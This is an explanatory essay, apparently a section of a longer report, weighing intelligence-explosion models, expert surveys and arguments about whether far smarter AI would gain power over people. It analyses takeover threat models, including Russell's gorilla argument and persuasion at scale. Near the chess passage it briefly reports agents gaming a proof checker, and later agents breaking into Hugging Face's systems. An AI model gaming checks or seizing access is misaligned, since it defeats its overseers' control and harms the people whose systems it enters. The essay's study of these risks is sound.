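*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r, whose central values range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these estimates include values above and below 1, but the range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

Even that estimate may be too high. Researchers have measured r during a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may have credited better software with gains that came from, or depended on, larger computers. They also have to estimate how much research went into each improvement, for example by counting the people who publish papers. If the number of people they leave out grew faster than the number they count, the estimate of r will be too high. However, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training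 run, which could make them too low.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that a model with a single measure of research implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is implausible, as is the idea that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's efficiency, which is how much research it produces with a given amount of computing, from its capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. A software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

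If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. Let α be the share of research that AI can do, and let σ, between 0 and 1, measure how easily more of one kind of research can make up for less of another. Even with unlimited AI labour, the most research that anyone could do is

human-only research × (1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − σ)).

With α at 90 per cent and σ at 0, the ceiling is ten times what people could do without AI. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the ceiling is about 370 times. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

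To estimate the efficiency condition, Tadepalli compares two growth rates. AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Expressed as a ratio of logarithms, this gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

To calculate the capability ratio, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and an estimate of how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The capability ratio is 3.45 after removing the part of the trend that comes from larger computers. The capability and efficiency ratios both have to exceed 1, so efficiency is the likely obstacle.

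Neither figure is precise. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the inputs were chosen. The rate of efficiency progress affects the result most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

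The model assumes that AI companies will have enough computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues discuss evidence that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grew. Nobody knows whether experiments do need this. Developers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, but some improvements may show up only at full scale.

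### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better software, designing better computer chips, and, with robots, building more chips. For each, it estimates the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work, and how far effective compute could grow before approaching physical limits.

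| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 1 trillion-fold |
| Better chips | Many months, to manufacture them | about 65% | about 1 million-fold |
| More chips | Years, to build factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold |

The chances rise down the table because the later loops rest on stronger evidence. The software forecast relies on disputed estimates of r like those above. The chip forecast uses historical data suggesting that each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The expected return on research labour alone is lower but still probably above one. For chip factories, if robots can build everything that robots and factories need, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast.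 Any improvement in the robots' design would then make growth accelerate.

The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. They call these figures very rough, and the figures exclude regulation, conflict and other things people might do to slow AI down.

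They describe three outcomes as fairly plausible. In the gradual one, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate progress, so a large gap comes only after robots and new factories are built. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly but slows after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and hardware drives later progress. In the rapid one, software brings a millionfold gain or more within months. Humans have 86,000 times as many neurons as honeybees, so the bumpy software explosion would stop short of that ratio and the rapid one would pass it. Their estimates don't settle which of these two is more likely.

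In any of these cases, Davidson and colleagues think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, the fastest pace that Bostrom discussed in 2014. Training runs take too long and computing power is limited. But they see no firm reason to rule out effective compute eventually doubling every day or so. It now doubles about every three months, so this would be about a hundred times as fast.

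*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a faster transition. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI that can do all of a leading company's programming. This is only one possible course of events, and the accuracy of its dates depends on assumptions like those about r.

Another model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), includes the wider economy, where AI raises output and some of that output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. At a singularity, the quantities in the model become infinite, which can't happen in practice, so the simulation doesn't show how large the gap would be.

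### What surveys ask about the gap

A survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. People at conferences on AGI gave 15 and 90 per cent, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 5 and 50 per cent.

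The 10 per cent for the first two years is roughly what we would expect if the chance were the same every year, though it looks like doubt about a sudden jump. A constant chance of 4.5 per cent a year gives 75 per cent over thirty years and 9 per cent over two. It would also give an even chance of a large gap within 15 years. The respondents disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points in their answers for thirty years.

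The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by AI Impacts, put a similar question to people who publish at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of human-level AI. This is lower than the 75 per cent in the earlier survey, but that survey asked about "most professions", which is an easier standard. A constant chance of 3 per cent a year would add up to 60 per cent over thirty years, and would reach 50 per cent after about 23 years. The median respondent also gave an 80 per cent chance that, thirty years after human-level AI, technology would be improving dramatically faster, for instance ten times as fast.

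These respondents were not especially sceptical of an intelligence explosion. In the 2022 edition, 54 per cent thought an argument for one was at least about as likely to be right as wrong, up from 51 per cent in 2016. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the argument as it appeared in the next edition, which was that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could speed up greatly in less than five years. AI Impacts asked each participant only one of three questions about it.

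In the economic models, a large gap can emerge within months or a few years, while the survey answers suggest a couple of decades. The estimates differ partly because the models leave out many delays. They also differ because the survey respondents were judging AI by a much more demanding standard than efficiency, since they had to imagine machines far ahead of every surgeon, plumber and teacher.

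Their forecasts also started from a demanding definition of human-level AI. AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" and defines it as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such an AI would already rank above people in the sense discussed earlier, so part of any gap would have opened before the thirty years began. The period would start sooner under DeepMind's definition of AGI, which requires AI only to match the median person.

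### Why arrival dates are a different forecast

The fourth edition of the AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, received much more attention for its arrival dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's 1,580 respondents, who answered in December 2024, gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI researchers therefore expect human-level AI sooner than they used to, but these dates do not show whether they expect a large gap to follow more quickly.

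If human-level AI arrives in 2042 and a vast gap follows 23 years later, the gap would appear in about 2065. This is only a rough estimate of what such researchers might expect, because the two figures come from different editions of the survey and medians for separate questions can't strictly be added.

The wording can also change the answers by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, respondents gave 2098, 56 years later. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two questions are similar, and such different answers about arrival should make us cautious about answers on the gap, which is harder to picture. The sample may be unrepresentative too. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts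 used to find respondents.

In a smaller survey in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and superintelligence separately. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, while 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence did. Another 20.6 per cent expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, against just over half for AGI. The survey gives no estimate of the time between the two, because Cybernews did not ask for one.

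### AI's share of AI research in 2026

The models assume that AI does most or all AI research, and AI companies have started to publish how much it does now. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To calculate the second share, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how much of it AI had taken over. Anthropic has published only totals, as Tadepalli points out, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

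Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report on how its researchers use AI. The median researcher used about $50 worth of AI a day in April and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. A twelvefold rise in spending does not necessarily mean that the researchers got twelve times as much done.

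Tadepalli's formula suggests why the effect on progress could still be modest. If we treat Anthropic's 26 per cent as the share of research that AI can do, unlimited AI labour would raise total research to at most 2.2 times what people could do alone with σ at 0.61, or 1.35 times with σ at 0. The comparison is rough, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and Anthropic did not design its measure for this model. But the limit would rise quickly as AI became able to do more of the work. With σ at 0.61, it would reach ten times once AI could do about 59 per cent.

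Epoch's capability index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, with no recent acceleration. This is weak evidence about the latest systems, because the models it covers came from research done months earlier. Recent AI systems also remain unreliable. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which examines whether AI helps AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis for the conclusion that the productivity gains are not yet large enough, although gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

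Two of the economists were less definite in a note published by METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their estimates of the model's numbers "very loose". They find it hardest to estimate how much a more capable AI would speed up the discovery of better algorithms, the relationship that matters most for Good's argument.

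They also found that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when the help makes growth accelerate or when AI needs no people at all. This may explain why as many as 26.2 per cent of researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AI could already improve itself recursively. They are right under the first meaning, since AI writes most of Anthropic's code, but the evidence so far is against them under the others.

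Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to AI research, but that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because each additional agent will repeat more of what the others have done and complex systems will become harder to improve. The models above partly account for this through λ, which measures how much extra researchers add. Ho and Whitfill's estimates give an average λ above 1, meaning that doubling the researchers more than doubled the pace of progress. That seems optimistic for millions of copies of one model, which may well have the same ideas, and there is no data on groups that large.

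### How large a gap the forecasts describe

None of these models or surveys forecasts that AI will exceed people in ability by as much as people exceed bees. Several contain numbers as large as the 86,000-fold difference in neurons, but those numbers measure computing or labour.

One such number is the size of an AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. In a test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours:

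10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000.

If future systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of about ten. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires the work of roughly 300,000 experts. A company with expert-level AI in every field might have more than sixty times that much labour on the first day, and could meet the definition very soon if the copies worked well together. That would be a large gap in tasks performed, though not necessarily in understanding.

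Davidson and colleagues give a second number, an estimate of how much better software could make AI. They assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computing as a person's brain uses while learning. Better software could eliminate that difference and then make AI about 10 million times as efficient as the brain at learning. This is more than a hundred times the ratio of human to bee neurons, but it is a very uncertain estimate of what physics might allow, not a forecast that anyone will achieve it.

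They also convert effective compute into ability by comparing successive GPT models. Each step, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. An 86,000-fold increase would be about 1.6 steps, which is less than the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Improving software as far as possible would add up to about four steps. Nobody knows how many such steps separate a bee from a person, and the method relies on each further thousandfold increase bringing the same improvement.

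Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* says that other people usually picture a final stage in which AI is "to humans as humans are to mice". By neuron count, that is a much smaller gap than the one between humans and honeybees. The essay gives no date for this stage. It forecasts that the period when AI is only modestly ahead of people will last for years, "if not decades".

One reason the essay gives for a slow transition is that AI research depends on expensive experiments as well as good ideas. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at this research. Greater intelligence would help only a little if most of the work is routine, but it could help enormously if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in the available data.

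A second reason is that there may be less room to exceed human ability on more complicated tasks. Computers beat people by an enormous factor at multiplication and by a much smaller one at chess. When the essay appeared, they were still well behind competent people at programming and writing novels. The essay suggests that beyond some level of ability, each further gain on a complicated problem may require too many resources, and that people may already be near that level. Programming no longer fits the pattern as well, since AI companies now use AI to write most of their code. The essay acknowledged that it was too soon to tell whether the pattern would last.

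## Whether much greater intelligence would bring much greater power

People exceed bees in both power and intelligence, and writers who expect AI to exceed people by as much usually have power in mind. But greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring greater power. Someone who reaches into a wild hive with bare hands will probably be badly stung. Beekeepers can handle bees because they have smoke, veils and purpose-built hives, and few of them could have invented all three.

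### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people do. Bostrom attributes this to our cleverer brains, and concludes that our fate would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this "the gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that the apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

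Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the reasoning in three steps:

1. Our intelligence gives us power over the world and over other species.
2. We will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. We will therefore have to keep power, forever, over entities far more powerful than we are.

He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Power in this sense is relative, since a gorilla can find fruit but can't stop people from felling the tree. A machine would need no malice or consciousness to override what people want, because a badly specified objective and great competence would be enough.

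The conclusion follows only if intelligence brings power to machines as it did to people. In the same essay, Russell rejects a single scale of intelligence, which makes this harder to judge. He points out that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program plans very well but can't remember. So we need to know which abilities gave people power over gorillas, and whether AI will be far ahead of people in those abilities.

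Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that people who use the gorilla comparison skip this question. He was reacting to podcasts in late September, and traces the comparison to a 2015 radio interview with Bostrom. He argues that the comparison helps listeners picture helplessness but doesn't explain what the machine can do, or how its abilities would become power over people who resist it. He also says that speakers move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", although each step needs its own argument.

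That criticism is fair to a radio interview but less fair to Bostrom's book, which on its first page names three abilities that set humans apart: thinking abstractly, communicating complex thoughts, and accumulating culture over generations. These abilities led to better technology and denser populations, which led to more ideas. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Capacity therefore grows more than a million times as fast now as it did in 5000 BC, which fits the view, discussed earlier, that people owe most of their power to culture rather than to cleverer individuals.

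This answers Brock's question for humans but makes the step to AI less direct. People already have language and culture, so AI would have to use them much better than we do, or get power in some other way.

A large gap in power might not require a large gap in general intelligence, as one of Brock's examples suggests. He imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they don't need, and says its sales would not prove that it understood what it was doing. He is right, but the system would still give its owner a good deal of influence.

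### Chess and delivery routes

Even where AI is clearly better than people, each further gain in ability may be worth less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. In chess we can put numbers on it. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the Elo rating system gives a player rated d points below an opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

For a player rated 800 points lower, this is 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

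| Stronger player's lead in rating | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The first 400 points of rating lead raise the stronger player's expected score by 41 percentage points, the next 400 add 8, and the 400 after that add less than 1. The best program of 2020, with the 676-point lead mentioned earlier, has an expected score of 98 per cent against the highest-rated person ever, so even a perfect player could score only two percentage points higher against that person.

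For the weaker player, though, each extra 400 points in the rating gap makes the expected score roughly ten times smaller. Returns diminish in chess because the stronger player already wins almost every game, which does not help the weaker player.

Chess is also fairer than most conflicts, since both sides start with the same pieces. Strong players sometimes remove one of their own pieces to give a weaker opponent a chance, and anyone would lose with enough pieces missing. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the land, factories and power stations. But the real world has no fixed rules. A program that found a bug in the software running the game could win without playing a good move, much as agents at the simulated mathematics conference described earlier got past the proof checker.

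Route planning has a different kind of ceiling. Suppose a van has to visit 20 addresses in a loop. There are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, but an experienced dispatcher can get close to the shortest without comparing them all, by linking nearby addresses and avoiding crossed paths. If the shortest route is 100 kilometres and the dispatcher's is 104, no planner, however intelligent, could save more than 4 kilometres, or 3.8 per cent.

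The 4-kilometre limit applies only to the problem as the dispatcher was given it. People may do much worse on harder versions, with thousands of vans and fixed delivery times, so there may be more room for improvement there. A cleverer planner might also move the warehouse, or find a way to make half the deliveries unnecessary.

A few per cent can also matter a great deal when firms compete. Suppose a haulage firm spends £96 to earn £100, and all its costs rise with distance. A rival with the best routes would spend about £92.30 and make £7.70 instead of £4. It could cut its prices by 5 per cent and still make a profit, while the first firm would lose money if it did the same. Since power in Russell's sense depends on what others can do, a small lead in performance can sometimes bring a large lead in power.

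### Why daily life has changed so little

In July 2026, on his blog Noahpinion, Smith asked why very capable AI had changed the world so little. He thinks machines smarter than people are certainly here, though the uneven test results discussed earlier don't support so strong a claim. Most people use AI every day, and companies are building data centres quickly. Yet people still commute, sit at a computer and collect a salary. AI has not disrupted employment much, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing.

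Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames poor governance and other bottlenecks for the slow economic effect. Smith was more interested in another possibility: that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there are few real tasks, chess being one, in which human limitations are so severe that AI can far outperform people. In many others, they argue, part of the error comes from chance, and nobody can remove it. They predict that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

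Chaos limits forecasts even where nothing happens by chance. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present grows rapidly. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, which doubles every two days. After about 13 days the error is 10 degrees and the forecast is useless. Instruments 86,000 times as precise, to borrow the ratio of human to honeybee neurons, would allow 16.4 more doublings:

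16.4 × 2 ≈ 33 days.

So an enormous improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about a month. A smarter forecaster with the old instruments would extend it by even less, because it couldn't recover information that nobody had collected. Clifford Sosin, also quoted by Smith, says more generally that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but doesn't produce new facts.

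However, an AI with fast sensors and the means to act could steer a system whose distant future it couldn't predict. A cyclist can't predict every wobble in the next minute, but can correct each one as it comes.

### Experiments and factories

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, emphasizes such corrections in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. In 1903, Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He designed his aeroplane to be stable, but the small models he had tested didn't scale up, and the aeroplane crashed into the Potomac. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, expected their machine to be unstable and designed it so the pilot could keep correcting it. They also tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

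Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs input and is more useful when that input is fast and clear. AI has done well in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have plenty of data and quick, definite answers. Curing cancer, by contrast, requires experiments on living bodies, which may take years. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. Since people apply AI first where feedback is fastest, Mukunda expects AI to be less useful on the problems that remain.

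His main historical evidence is the Manhattan Project, which gathered some of the best physicists in the world to build the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, the laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent.

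The Manhattan Project's spending shows that the physicists couldn't have made a bomb by thinking alone. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of it, but that share doesn't measure how much the thinking contributed, because without the laboratory the other 96 per cent would have bought nuclear material and no bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been essential but would have failed alone. The plants also depended on a great deal of scientific work. If someone had found a much cheaper way to separate uranium, the project would have needed less construction, but we can't tell from the actual spending whether that was possible.

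Mukunda also cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that progress in chips takes many more researchers than it used to. He sees the same pattern in physics. Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once easily done first-rate work, but first-rate physicists now struggled to do even second-rate work.

Falling productivity per researcher is good evidence that discoveries get harder. But chips kept improving throughout those decades because companies kept hiring researchers, and AI could supply many more. Mukunda's point about experiments is harder to answer.

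Some of the people Mukunda criticises agree with part of his argument. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in an essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. But he also wrote that superintelligence might not help much in particle physics, because physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He and Mukunda disagree mostly about how many important problems resemble particle physics.

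### How much room there is above people

All of these arguments are about what AI would gain from becoming far more intelligent than people, and they assume that it can. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space*, doubts this assumption. He treats intelligence as an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one perceives, remembers and wants. Humans and machines only approximate this ideal. For intelligence to grow exponentially, each generation of AI would have to improve on the last by at least the same percentage. He isn't convinced that there is enough room between humans and the ideal for this to continue for more than a few generations.

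The number of generations depends on how close humans already are to the ideal. If people were at 80 per cent of it and each generation of AI were 5 per cent better than the last, there would be room for only four generations, compared with 94 if people were at 1 per cent. Rosenbloom doesn't estimate this figure for humans, and nobody else has a good estimate.

The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith also quotes, takes a similar view. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements are barely noticeable beyond a certain point. He accepts that smart individuals have not yet reached the limit. Smith had earlier suggested that we might be close to it in some areas and far from it in others. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary man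 when discussing where to have lunch.

Choosing lunch may be a poor test, because a better choice gains so little. On large decisions, people are probably far from the best possible choice. In a 2020 interview with the physicist Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell explained that a computer could take billions of years to work out the best action in a complicated situation. Neither people nor machines can be perfectly rational, so the important question is how much closer machines can get than people.

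Russell also thinks people are better at planning ahead than they seem. The Go program AlphaGo could look ahead about 50 moves. Fifty commands to a person's muscles would cover about a tenth of a second. Yet someone who decides to take a doctorate is planning five or six years ahead, or perhaps a trillion such commands. People manage this by planning at several levels at once, from the career down to the next keystroke. A machine that calculated much faster but couldn't organise its plans in this way might still be worse than people at running anything in the real world.

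### Small advantages, many copies

Even if AI were only slightly better than people at each thing it did, the advantages could add up. If one of two rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, it will come out ahead about 84 per cent of the time over 101 rounds, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time over 1,001. Businesses, armies and political parties also compete in many small ways, though one early disaster can end the contest before small advantages add up.

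Advantages can also multiply. A manufacturer that gets 5 per cent more out of each of 20 successive stages ends up with about 2.7 times as much (1.05²⁰). This works only if every stage can improve, because a single machine that nobody can speed up limits the whole line to its pace.

The ability to make copies is a more powerful advantage. Smith points out that nobody knows how to raise the birth rate by much, but anyone with money can build another data centre and run more AI agents. He compares this with discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

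Russell estimates that world output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, to give everyone on Earth a living standard at about the 88th percentile of the United States. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years. He argues that general-purpose AI could achieve this without revolutionary new technologies, by using existing ones more effectively and at greater scale. But he leaves politics and economics aside, and the increase would require a great many robots, so Mukunda's question about who builds the factories still applies.

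A final reply is that new technologies take time to spread, because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators have to approve new products. A lack of visible change in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that intelligence is worth little. If slow adoption is the main cause, the effects of today's models should keep growing for years even if nobody releases a better one. If the cause is diminishing returns to intelligence, better models should make little difference even to firms that have fully adapted. Smith was writing too early to tell which explanation is right.

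Slow adoption protects people only where AI needs their cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, for example, did not need anyone to adopt them first.

### A contest with expert persuaders

Greater intelligence might bring power through persuasion, which doesn't require factories. AI might be better than people at winning elections even if it never becomes much better at predicting them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of skilled people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

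In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers subtracted the change in ratings among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

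The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising company, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

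| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while the best person moved them by an estimated 9.9 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

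This is a clear lead over experts, but it is far smaller than the gap between people and bees. AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters and about 1.4 times as persuasive as the best individual. These ratios are meaningful, at least for conversations of this kind, because the persuasive effect has a unit and a true zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's lead to the length and speed of its messages. These averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

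So the AI seems to have won by volume and speed rather than by better arguments. Returns diminish here too. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If another tripling added the same amount, the AI would need about 110 claims in a conversation to gain those 4 points, and few people would read them all.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

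Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a follow-up about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

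A lead of this size could still bring considerable power if AI could repeat it often enough. A service that ran a million 14-minute conversations at once could hold about 100 million a day. The canvassers in the study had each typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers, so the service would hold as many in a day as 10,000 canvassers had in total. But the participants were paid to talk to a stranger, and most people are not. Friends, doctors and colleagues may also be more persuasive than any stranger, human or AI. The experiment is better evidence that AI could gain power by running many copies than that it could talk anyone into anything.

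### Results in mathematics

Mathematics is a more direct test of whether there is much room above human level, because a valid proof does not depend on luck or charm. Mukunda reports that OpenAI announced its models had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. He adds that AI settled an important open question in quantum cryptography, and that the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are now almost easy for the best models.

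The Navier–Stokes solution is a company's claim about its own model, and the prize rules require a published solution to survive two years of scrutiny. The Jacobian and cryptography results are also reported rather than verified, because the evidence for them here is Smith's account. If the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture consists of an explicit counterexample, it could be easy to check, since anyone with algebra software could test it.

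If most of the results hold up, human mathematicians were not close to the limit of what a mind can do, and Rosenbloom's doubt looks much weaker for mathematics. We still wouldn't know how large the gap is. Mukunda says mathematicians had been unable to solve the Navier–Stokes problem since the 1930s, and ninety years is about 9,000 times as long as 88 hours. That ratio doesn't measure the gap, because nobody worked on the problem continuously for ninety years and the models had learned from the mathematics that people developed in the meantime.

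The results would not show a matching gap in power either. An AI can prove a theorem about fluids without gaining control of a river, a pipeline or a power station. Cryptography is a more likely exception, because codes protect money and secrets, and breaking one could give an AI or its owner immediate access to both. But Smith describes the cryptography result only as the answer to a very important open question, and that answer may not affect any code in use.
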